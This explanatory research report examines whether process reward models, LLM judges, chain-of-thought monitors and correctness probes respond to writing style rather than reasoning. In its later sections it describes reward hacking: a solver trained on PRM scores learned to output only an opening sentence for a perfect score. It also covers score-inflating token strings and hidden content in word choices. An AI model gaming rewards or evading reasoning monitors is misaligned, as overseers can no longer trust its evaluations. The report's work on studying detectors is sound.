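# When detectors of reasoning quality respond to writing style instead of substance

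## What the detectors do and how style can mislead them

Large language models that solve mathematics problems, write code or operate a computer usually write out their working before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is ordinary text that includes intermediate results, false starts and corrections. People can read only a small fraction of what the models write, so developers have built automatic systems, called detectors here, that take a trace and return a score or a verdict. Developers use detectors to train models, choose among candidate answers and watch for misbehavior.

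Most detectors are learned models. In their training examples, good reasoning tends to be written in a certain style, perhaps orderly and confident, with the right connectives in the right places, so a detector can learn to recognize the style instead of the reasoning. Style here means wording, tone, formatting, verbosity, and anything else that can change while every claim and inference stays the same. Substance means the claims in the trace and whether each step follows.

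### Four kinds of detector

A process reward model (PRM) scores a trace step by step. At each step, it takes the question and all the steps so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which developers commonly read as the probability that the reasoning is still sound. An early landmark, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), had people mark 800,000 steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead cuts the trace off after a given step, has a model finish it eight times from there, and labels the step good if any of the eight continuations reaches the known answer. Other developers ask a general language model to check each step, and *LeanPRM* (2026) derives its labels from Lean, a program that mechanically checks formal proofs.

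These labels measure different things. A continuation can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a right one, so the continuation method estimates how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on different labels and tested how well each could find the first error in a solution. On a 0–100 score that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, compared with 46.5 for a language model's labels and 40.1 for continuation labels, although the human set was less than a third the size of the others. The order reversed, by small margins, when the same PRMs had to pick the best of eight answers, so a PRM can be decent at picking right answers but poor at finding wrong steps.

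A step's label in Lean can also depend on how its translation is written. In one *LeanPRM* example, the mathematics of a step is sound, but the step gets an "incorrect" label because its Lean translation names a library lemma in a form that the installed library does not accept.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of PRMs into two kinds. When a model is answering a question, a PRM can rank finished answers or guide a search through partial ones. In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores serve as the reward, so the model being trained learns to produce whatever raises them.

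A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts or trains to give a verdict on an answer, a proof or a record of an agent's work. A prompt can be enough, in which case the judge needs no labels of its own. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges. Each model received a problem and a candidate proof, in one setting with a reference solution and a marking scheme as well, and graded the proof from 0 to 7. None agreed with the expert grades as well as the two human annotators agreed with each other. Developers still use judges' grades as a training reward, as they did for *QED-Nano* (2026), a small theorem-proving model.

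A CoT monitor is an oversight tool that reads a trace for signs of misbehavior or undisclosed influences, such as a plan to tamper with a test or an unmentioned hint that changed the answer. It typically outputs an alarm or a suspicion score. Developers check it on staged scenarios, where they know what the agent did. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask developers to report how well monitors do with the agent's actions alone, with the trace alone, and with both, since the gap shows what reading the reasoning adds. A monitor also depends on the trace containing evidence of these problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates this property, monitorability, from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning.

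A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal activations, not its text. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut long traces into chunks, each with an intermediate answer, and had another language model label each answer right or wrong. They then trained the probe on the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each chunk. The probe outputs the probability that the answer is right, and stopping the model once that probability was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Style can still affect the probe's input, because the procedure starts a new line of reasoning wherever a paragraph contains a marker such as "wait" or "alternatively". A model that never used those words would give the probe different chunks.

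"False positive" is ambiguous across these four, because a positive verdict means approval from a judge but an alarm from a monitor. This report therefore uses "wrongly accepted" for bad reasoning that passes and "wrongly flagged" for innocent reasoning that a monitor reports.

### One trace in three versions

One small example is finding how much change Maya gets when she buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar bill.

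| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 20 − 12 = 8, so the change is 8 dollars. |
| Restyled | Let's find the price first: at 3 dollars a pen, 4 pens come to 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | Therefore, taking 12 from 20, we see that Maya gets 8 dollars back. |
| With an error, same style | 4 pens cost 4 × 3 = 14 dollars. | 20 − 14 = 6, so the change is 6 dollars. |

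Scoring the original and then the restyled version is a restyling test. Write R for the score that a detector gives to a trace. Two quantities follow, each of which a researcher would average over many traces:

- Style sensitivity is the size of the change from R(original) to R(restyled). Ideally it is zero.
- Error sensitivity is R(original) − R(with error). Ideally it is large.

Style sensitivity and error sensitivity are independent, so a detector that ignores wording may also ignore the logic. For example, a detector that gives every trace 0.9 has zero sensitivity to both. Another detector can catch the false product in the third row and still mark down the second row for being chatty. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) therefore test the two separately in *Reward Under Attack*. They found that rewording barely changed the average score of either of two PRMs, while inserting a false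 assumption into the reasoning lowered one PRM's score by 0.78 and the other's by only 0.15.

In the third row, the second step is a correct subtraction given the wrong 14, so it is not obvious that the step deserves a low score. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They judge correctness over the whole trace so far, so every step after an error inherits the error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it, and they let a later step return the trace to a correct state. Whether a detector should give step 2 a low score therefore depends on the convention, though a low score for step 1 is uncontroversial.

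Both sensitivities also depend on aggregation, the rule that turns step scores into one score for the trace. Suppose a PRM gives each of ten steps 0.95. The mean and the minimum are both 0.95, but the product is about 0.60. If every step is split in two without changing the content, and each half still gets 0.95, the mean and minimum stay the same but the product drops to about 0.36, so the rule alone makes the detector sensitive to style. Lightman and colleagues, who used the product, noted a slight bias against solutions with more steps; Wang and colleagues used the minimum. The mean has the opposite weakness, because the other steps in a long trace can dilute an error. If one of the ten steps is wrong and gets 0.1, the minimum falls to 0.1 but the mean falls only to about 0.87. Some PRMs use the score at the last step, which works only if that score reflects everything before it.

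### Where the line blurs

For pens and change the split between style and substance is clean. Elsewhere it frays.

In "the total is probably 12," the word "probably" can be a verbal habit or a claim about confidence, which may be accurate or inaccurate. An editor who deletes it as a matter of tone may therefore change what the sentence claims. A detector that lowers its score when "probably" appears may be responding to the habit or to real information about how far to trust the step.

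The order of statements can also convey logic. Tiwari and colleagues give a sample rewording of a step in which Josh has 2 apples, gets two more, and so has 4. The reordered version puts the conclusion first and uses the word "since" to keep the inference intact. Without that word, the step would read as an unsupported assertion followed by two facts. Moving material between steps is riskier, because a PRM that scores each step from the preceding text alone would score the conclusion before its grounds appeared, and a lower score might then be correct.

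Shortening a trace can remove a justification along with the padding, and whether that counts as damage depends on how errors are labeled. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark of errors in worked solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. A rewrite that drops a justification but keeps the solution valid is therefore a change of substance under LeanPRM's convention and only a change of style under ProcessBench's.

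Wording may also affect the model that wrote the trace in a way no reader can see. Davies and Bearman describe traces that carry hidden content in particular word choices or orderings. The usual check is to paraphrase the trace, let the model continue from the paraphrase, and see whether its performance drops. If it does, the model was relying partly on the original phrasing. Correctness probes are also exposed to style because they take activations as input, and activations shift whenever the words do. A probe's design cannot prevent this, so at best the probe learns to disregard those shifts.

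### Why accuracy on natural traces cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by collecting traces as the model naturally writes them and counting how often the detector is right. An example shows what this count can hide. Its numbers are invented, though real links between words and correctness exist. A model writes 1,000 traces, of which 700 are correct. The word "therefore" appears in 90% of the correct traces and 30% of the incorrect ones.

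| | Contains "therefore" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right traces | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong traces | 90 | 210 | 300 |

A detector that accepts a trace whenever the word occurs gets 630 + 210 = 840 cases right. Its accuracy is 84%, compared with 70% for a detector that accepts every trace, even though it does no arithmetic.

Ordinary training can produce such a detector. PRMs and probes commonly learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which for each example is −log of the probability that the detector gave to the true label. This loss depends only on the labels and scores, not on how the detector arrived at the scores. A detector that ignores the traces does best by giving each one a 0.7 chance of being right, for an average loss of about 0.61. One that responds only to the word can give 630/720 = 0.875 when the word is present and 70/280 = 0.25 when it is absent. That lowers the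 average loss to about 0.43, so minimizing the loss favors relying on the word over ignoring the traces.

If the model starts writing "therefore" in every trace, the detector's accuracy falls to 70%, and it wrongly accepts all 300 bad traces, up from 90. Its cross-entropy rises to about 0.72, which is worse than ignoring the traces altogether. The model's style could change this way because its developer used the detector's score as a reward, or because a user asked for formal prose. The model could also do it by choice, which requires some CoT controllability (how often a model can follow an instruction about the way it writes its own reasoning). A reader who sees 70% in a results table, without knowing that 70% of the traces were right, could take it for a modest decline.

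AUROC is less vulnerable to this problem. It is the probability that a detector scores a random right trace above a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. In the original set, the probability that the right trace contains the word and the wrong one doesn't is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The two traces tie with probability 0.34, when both contain the word or both lack it. Half of that is 0.17, so the AUROC is 0.80. Once every trace contains the word, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

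AUROC can also mislead when a test set mixes many problems. Most right–wrong pairs then compare attempts at different problems, and a detector can rank those well by telling easy problems from hard ones. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), such pairs made up about 99% of all pairs. One measure of a model's certainty had an AUROC of 0.80 over all pairs but 0.58 over pairs from the same problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports a probe whose early signal looked real when problems were pooled but was indistinguishable from chance within a single problem.

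Only deliberately changing the traces can show whether a detector with a given accuracy and AUROC responds to style or substance. Suppose a second detector redoes the calculations, but imperfectly, accepting 630 of the 700 right traces and rejecting 210 of the 300 wrong ones. On the natural traces, its accuracy is 84% and its AUROC, with a plain yes-or-no output, is 0.80, both the same as the word-spotter's. If we add "therefore" to every trace, the word-spotter's verdicts change but the second detector's don't.

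*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a monitor that had to tell whether an authority's hint had changed a model's answer. The monitor succeeded on a small balanced set of cases, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. The monitor may have used the reasoning trace, but its success is not evidence that it did.

Natural traces can still help show whether a detector relies on style. Someone who already suspects the word "therefore" can pick out the 160 traces where it is a misleading sign of correctness, the 70 correct traces without it and the 90 incorrect traces with it. A detector that only looks for the word will fail on all of them. This works only for features that someone thought to list, and in real traces a suspect word tends to correlate with problem difficulty, length and many other features. A restyling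 test can change many features at once while holding the problem fixed. However, the person or model doing the rewriting may introduce an error or quietly fix one, and then a change in the score could come from either the style or the reasoning.

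## Which words in reasoning traces go with right answers

A detector can learn a shortcut from natural traces only if the shortcut sometimes works in them. Certain words do go with wrong answers in these traces, but the links are much weaker than the invented one for "therefore", and they vary from model to model.

### Words that go with errors

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, collected reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models solved 72.5% and 69.1%, respectively, of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH. Both got about 9% right on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions from many fields.

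They measured three kinds of feature:

- Length is the number of words in the trace.
- Sentiment shift is the gap between the most positive and the most negative moment in the trace, as rated by another language model. It counts as positive if the tone brightens and negative if it darkens.
- For wording, they took each common word and divided the accuracy of the traces that contain it by the overall accuracy. They also computed a hedging rate, the share of sentences with an expression such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that".

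Individual words predicted errors best. Averaged over the two models and two benchmarks, traces containing "guess" were right 0.67 times as often as traces in general, those containing "stuck" 0.70 times, and those containing "hard" 0.72 times. The hedging rate predicted errors less well. Its correlation with accuracy on Omni-MATH was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.14 for Claude. On HLE the correlations were −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude figure is compatible with zero.

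Almost no words predicted correct answers. Only "so" went with higher accuracy in all four cases, and that difference could have been due to chance. Mathematical words, including "therefore", scored well on average, but Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attribute this to both models doing better on HLE's mathematics questions than on the rest. A detector that learned from these traces to favor "therefore" would partly be detecting the subject of the question. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studied models' explanations of how they had categorized classroom talk, did find more causal language in correct outputs and more "might" and "I think" in incorrect ones.

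Trace length was not a general signal of accuracy. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by about 6 points per extra 1,000 words for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 for Claude, but on HLE accuracy showed no pattern with length. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was also highest when the tone became slightly more positive, but on HLE it did not vary with sentiment.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from 25 words associated with errors. They tested it on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where guessing scores 50%. In the run for which they give full counts, it classified 68% of Omni-MATH traces and 61% of HLE traces correctly. A network trained on one benchmark and tested on the other scored 61–62%, but some of that transfer comes from choosing words that were associated with errors on both benchmarks. Adding length as a feature made the network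 worse. A simpler rule, under which an answer counts as wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most associated with errors, still reached 65% on Omni-MATH and 61% on HLE.

The models' own stated confidence did barely better than guessing, at 51–52%, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The researchers turned each confidence into a verdict with a weighted coin flip, which discards much of the information in a ranking.

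A detector that looks for particular words gets a real but weak signal from these traces. The signal is also weak in final answers, which don't show the reasoning. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56.

### What reasoning training adds to a trace

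A cue can also become more common without becoming more informative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using 15 open models and six benchmarks, three of which include images. It compared "thinking" models, which developers train to write long traces, mostly with ordinary instruction-tuned ("instruct") models. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviors appeared in each of 15,282 traces.

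For each behavior b they computed its Behavioral Lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

One behavior is confidence calibration, which means that the certainty a trace expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. Among the text-only models, 99.6% of traces with this label reached the right answer, compared with 20.0% of those without it, a lift of +79.6 points. For acknowledged uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe", 51.4% of traces with the label were right, compared with 65.3% of those without it, a lift of −13.9 points.

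The table shows each behavior's lift across all text benchmarks. As an example of how common each behavior is, it also shows how many traces contained it on MATH-500, a set of math problems. The last column classifies each behavior as style or substance.

| Behavior | Thinking | Instruct | Lift | Style or substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment (uses the right facts or framework) | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | Substance |
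| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | Tone is style; its fit to the reasoning is substance |
| Self-awareness (notices missing information) | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 | Substance |
| Goal tracking | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 | Mostly style |
| Evidence citation | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 | Mostly substance |
| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 | Mostly style |
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | Words are style; a real revision is substance |
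| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | Words are style; a real alternative is substance |
| Acknowledged uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | Mostly style |

The three behaviors at the bottom are the ones that reasoning training amplifies. Across the six benchmarks, acknowledged uncertainty was three to seven times as common in thinking models as in instruct models, while confidence calibration was about equally common in both. Longer traces leave more room for doubt, but the gap in acknowledged uncertainty mostly remained when Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces of similar length. The gap also appears early in training. After supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the thinking version of OLMo-3 acknowledged uncertainty in 33.1% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the instruct version.

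Confidence calibration is hard to classify as style or substance because a change in tone can also change the meaning of a claim, as with the word "probably" earlier. Measuring calibration requires comparing a trace's tone with its reasoning, so counting hedges isn't enough.

Words that signal self-correction can appear when the model isn't correcting anything. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace where the model had settled on its answer and counted sentence openers such as "wait" and "but". Those two were among the most frequent markers both before and after that point. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on traces rich in reflection helped by improving models' first attempts rather than by teaching them to fix mistakes.

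Studies disagree about whether reconsidering is a good sign. Self-correction has a positive lift, but *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that shifts in approach in the middle of a trace were rare and generally went with lower accuracy. These findings measure different things, since a shift in approach is a narrower event than any correction. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, across ten reasoning models, more review of earlier steps went with lower accuracy. The share of steps in branches that the model later abandoned predicted correctness better than either review or length. That share reflects the structure of the argument, so it is much closer to substance than a count of the word "wait".

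### Difficulty, topic and the labeler

These links are all correlations, and a hard problem can cause both the hedging and the error. In Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' traces, the median hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on HLE, which is harder.

Nyandwi and colleagues tested whether problem difficulty explains the link between doubt and error. They had two small Qwen3 models, one thinking and one instruct, solve each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times, then compared traces of the same problem with and without a given behavior. Acknowledging uncertainty made no detectable difference to the thinking model's accuracy (+0.6 points), but the instruct model's accuracy was still 9.4 points lower in traces that did so. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also controlled for the problem, along with the model and trace length. It found that hedges were denser in wrong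 traces on one set of tasks, with no clear effect on another. Difficulty therefore explains some of the link between doubt and error, and for some models perhaps all of it.

The topic of the problem is a second confound. The 25 words in Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' classifier include "guess" and "stuck", but also "combination", "positions", "constraints" and "four", which seem to come from counting problems. Both models did worst on discrete mathematics. They got 58% and 55% of those problems right, compared with 78% and 76% in algebra. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognize the branch of mathematics.

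A more serious problem with the labels in the Behavioral Lift study is that GPT-4o had access to the correct answer while labeling. It marked 84.7% of the text traces with right answers as calibrated, but only 0.6% of those with wrong answers. The second figure is hard to believe, because a model that expresses doubt and then answers wrongly is often well calibrated, and 30.8% of the wrong traces acknowledged uncertainty. The label probably encodes some of the correctness it is supposed to predict.

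In Nyandwi and colleagues' data, only 3.4% of text traces that reached the right answer by bad reasoning got the calibration label, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning, so the label depends on more than the final answer. But the same judge labeled both calibration and reasoning quality in the same reading, so one overall impression could have produced both labels. Other language models mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but their agreement is weak support if they also saw the answer.

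I would therefore give little weight to the +79.6 or to the +80.3 for knowledge alignment. The result for acknowledged uncertainty is more reliable, because a judge can find "I'm not sure" in a trace without knowing whether the answer is right.

### When the next model writes differently

Suppose a developer built a detector on instruct models' traces that rejects any trace acknowledging uncertainty. By Nyandwi and colleagues' counts for text models, it would reject 11.9% of the wrong traces and 4.7% of the right ones. On thinking models, the same rule would reject 49.7% of the wrong traces and 34.9% of the right ones. Its AUROC would rise a little, from about 0.54 to 0.57, so the cue would rank traces no worse than before, but the cutoff would reject too many right traces. The developer could set a new cutoff with labeled traces from the new model, but often has none once the detector is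 in use.

How strongly a cue goes with right answers varies between models, as does how often it appears. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 traces containing "guess" were right about 30% of the time, against an average of 72.5% for that model. Claude traces containing the word were right about 55% of the time, against an average of 69.1%. The strength of a cue also varies with model size. In one family of vision models, the lift of self-correction fell from +30.0 at 2 billion parameters to +5.9 at 32 billion, while that of acknowledged uncertainty fell from −4.5 to −18.5.

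Further training can change how well surface features predict whether a model's answers are correct. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to surface features only, including length, hedges, connectives, "wait" and the density of digits. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics questions, its AUROC was 0.665 before training, 0.592 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and 0.741 after training that also rewarded well-supported confidence. They fitted a new classifier each time, so these figures measure that relationship separately at each stage. They did not test how well an old classifier would work on the newly trained model.

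Whether a cue goes with right or wrong answers seems to vary less between models than how strong or how frequent the cue is. The broad ranking of behaviors was similar across model families, and it held for seven frontier models on a set of graduate-level science questions, where acknowledged uncertainty had a lift of −23.2. The word "guess" went with wrong answers for both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude.

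An instruction can make a model express doubt much more often with only a small loss of accuracy. When Nyandwi and colleagues told a thinking model to express doubt at every step, the share of its MATH-500 traces acknowledging uncertainty rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. A detector that rejects traces expressing doubt would have rejected nearly all of them, even though about four in five reached the right answer.

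Trained PRMs have also had trouble with newer traces. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used four PRMs to pick 1,000 training examples from 59,000 reasoning traces. These PRMs had learned mainly from polished step-by-step solutions, whereas the traces branch and double back. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd PRM's picks did worse on all four test benchmarks than one trained on random picks. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in structure and format. To test this, they had the strongest PRM score only the tidy final response that follows each trace. Training on its new picks gave better results on three of the four benchmarks, but the gains were small, the largest being one extra problem out of 30.

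Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, found a larger effect. They gave three PRMs two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model made a mistake and then corrected it. The best PRM recognized 98% of the error-free solutions as correct and 88% of the self-corrected ones. The share fell from 93% to 59% for another PRM, and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd's. Part of that drop may be justified, since the second set contains real errors as well as the language of self-correction. Separating the two would require a restyling test that adds "wait" and "actually" to the error-free solutions.

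## Process reward models when traces are reworded and when models train on their scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues ran a restyling test on two PRMs and then used PRM scores as the reward for training a model. Rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed their scores, yet rewording the trained model's solutions removed 43% of the score gain from training. They conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and do not verify reasoning, but their data fit that description much better for one PRM than for the other.

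Tiwari and colleagues used PRMs from two families. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which has versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (1.5B and 7B), estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they took its score at the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is trained to locate the first wrong step, so they took its lowest step score.

### Eight edits to worked solutions

For the static test, Tiwari and colleagues took worked solutions from ProcessBench and had GPT-4o edit them in eight ways. They published the thousands of before-and-after pairs as PRM-BiasBench. Four of the edits change only the wording, so a reward model's score should stay the same. For example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together". The other four damage the reasoning or its fit with the question, so the score should fall. For example, one edit changes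 the distance to Jeff's work in the question from 3 miles to 8, but the solution still uses 3.

The table shows the mean change in score for each edit, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Add redundant words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Cut words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder statements within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
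| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Delete the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The standard deviations show that the near-zero means for the wording edits do not hide large rises and falls that cancel out. The root-mean-square change is below 0.09 for all four edits and both PRMs, so by this measure both PRMs have low style sensitivity.

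Error sensitivity is harder to read from the table, partly because of how Tiwari and colleagues validated the edits. GPT-4o checked that each reworded solution kept the same operations, results and conclusion, and that each damaged solution contained the intended damage. People then reviewed only the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. They therefore checked the damaged solutions where the PRM reacted strongly but not those where it failed to react, in which the damage may have been harmless.

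One of the published samples may be such a case. In a solution about a remainder on division by 20, GPT-4o inserted the assumption that a and b are both greater than 20. If no later step uses the assumption, the answer is still right, and a PRM that estimates the chance of success should lower its score only slightly. Skywork's small average drop of 0.15 may therefore combine missed errors with correct judgments. The scoring rules also widen the gap between the PRMs. Qwen's score is the minimum over all steps, so one bad step lowers it, while Skywork's is the score of the last step, which can recover if the rest of the solution is sound. Deleting the question raises a similar doubt, since a solution can be valid even when the question is missing.

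Tiwari and colleagues report inconsistent results for unrelated questions. Their text describes a peak in score changes at about −0.8 for Skywork and scores that stay high for Qwen, but in their table Qwen's score falls by more on average (0.32) than Skywork's (0.20). Both descriptions of Qwen can be true, because many unchanged scores and some large drops could produce that average. The descriptions of Skywork are hard to reconcile, because with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of the changes can be −0.8 or lower, whatever the shape of the distribution.

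This matters because Tiwari and colleagues argue that the PRMs have opposite blind spots, with Skywork noticing mismatched questions and Qwen missing them. Qwen's score fell by 0.85 when changed numbers meant that the question no longer matched the solution, which also counts against that claim. In one caption, they say that Qwen misses inserted assumptions, but the table shows that its score fell by an average of 0.78 when assumptions were inserted.

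### Training a model on the scores

Tiwari and colleagues ran the training test on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, called the solver here to distinguish it from the Qwen PRM. They trained it on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school contest, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each update, the solver writes several solutions to a problem, a reward function scores them, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. The PRM's score was the only reward, so the solver got no separate reward for a correct answer.

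With the 1.5B Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems peaked at 3–4%. Tiwari and colleagues describe the resulting solutions as elaborate but flawed.

With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stop. Such openers can also fool language-model judges. The sentence contains no error, and because a trace's score is its lowest step score, adding steps could not raise it. The solver got a perfect score mainly by leaving out the substance rather than by changing its style, and a PRM that checks only for wrong steps has no basis for penalizing the omission.

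The low accuracy in the Skywork run is weaker evidence than it looks, because a solver this small can barely do AIME problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the closely related Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, rose only from 0.1% to 4.2%. Its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 59.0% on MATH-500 and from 55.7% to 74.4% on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems. The comparison is loose because Zeng and colleagues trained on easier problems than Tiwari and colleagues did, but a perfect reward might also have left the solver at around 4% on AIME.

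When problems are this hard, most of what a PRM approves will be wrong even if the PRM ignores style. Suppose a share p of the solver's solutions are right, and a detector accepts all of those along with a share α of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then:

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives this as the limit on accuracy when such a detector picks one solution from a very large number of attempts. With α at 0.3, 77% of accepted solutions are right if the solver is right half the time, but only 6% are if it is right 2% of the time.

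Agrawal and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B model by GRPO on the scores of the same Qwen PRM and tested it on easier problems. It finished at 31.2% on GSM8K, 14.2% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME. They do not report its accuracy before training, but the first two figures are about half of what Zeng and colleagues measured for the base model. The two groups may have used different prompts and grading. If the comparison holds even roughly, training on the PRM's scores destroyed some of the ability the model already had. AIME accuracy could not have revealed this loss.

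### What the 43% measures

To find out how much of the gain in the Skywork run came from style, Tiwari and colleagues tested the trained solver on problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on. They rephrased its solutions as in the static test and scored them again.

| Solutions scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 0.246 |
| Trained solver | 0.641 |
| Trained solver, reworded | 0.472 |

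Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording then lowered it to 0.472, a drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 0.169 to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

The calculation compares a reworded score with one that is not reworded. Tiwari and colleagues report no score for the untrained solver's solutions after the same edit. Call that missing score b. With both sides reworded, the gain from training is 0.472 − b, so the share of the original gain that disappears is:

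1 − (0.472 − b) / 0.395

If rewording has no effect on the untrained solver's solutions, b is 0.246 and the share is 43%. If it lowers their score to 0.20, the share is 31%, and if it raises their score to 0.30, the share is 56%. GPT-4o might raise the score by polishing a small model's clumsy prose, or lower it by removing a phrase that the PRM scores highly in any solution. Scoring reworded solutions from the untrained solver would take little compute and would show which effect, if any, rewording has.

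GPT-4o may also have changed more than the style. This is a risk in any restyling test, but a greater one here because the meaning of an elaborate, flawed step is harder to preserve than that of a sound one. GPT-4o might turn a vague claim into a definite false one or drop something it cannot interpret. Changes to the ending matter most because Skywork's score comes from the last step. If a rewrite stated the final answer less explicitly, for example, the score could fall for a reason other than style. Tiwari and colleagues say that people reviewed large score changes in the static test, but they describe no such review for this one.

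Rephrasing largely preserves the equations, the layout and the order of the steps, so the 57% that survived includes anything in them that raises the score, such as an impressive but irrelevant calculation. Some of that is style by this report's definition, so the 57% does not measure sound reasoning. Accuracy was near zero during training, so the solver was clearly not learning to reach right answers.

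The model could still have learned to write better steps. AIME grades only the final answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, so a solution with nine good steps and one slip counts as a failure. Human labels for individual steps from before and after training would show whether the steps became more correct or only more convincing. Without those labels, the 43% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much style contributed.

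### Why rewording mattered more after training

Rephrasing lowered Skywork's score by an average of 0.02 in the static test and by 0.169 after training, roughly eight times as much. An earlier version of the study contained only the static test, and the edits Tiwari and colleagues tried gave them good reason to conclude that PRMs are generally robust to superficial edits.

Part of the difference may be due to model size rather than training, because the static figure comes from the 7B Skywork PRM and the other from the 1.5B version. Tiwari and colleagues used optimization to search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They found very effective ones for the 1.5B version but had little success with the 7B version or the Qwen PRM. The smaller version may therefore have been sensitive to style all along. Running the static test on the 1.5B version and training a solver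 on the 7B version's scores would separate the effects of size and training.

Scores also probably had less room to rise in the static test than in training. Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 on average after numbers were changed, so those solutions must have averaged at least 0.85 beforehand. If the wording edits started from similar solutions, a more flattering style could have raised Qwen's average score by at most 0.15. Skywork's corresponding drop of 0.45 sets a looser limit, but many of those solutions must also have scored fairly high. The untrained solver's AIME solutions averaged only 0.246. A static test on high-scoring solutions mainly shows whether rewording lowers the score of good reasoning, but a solver in training gains from wording that raises the score of bad reasoning.

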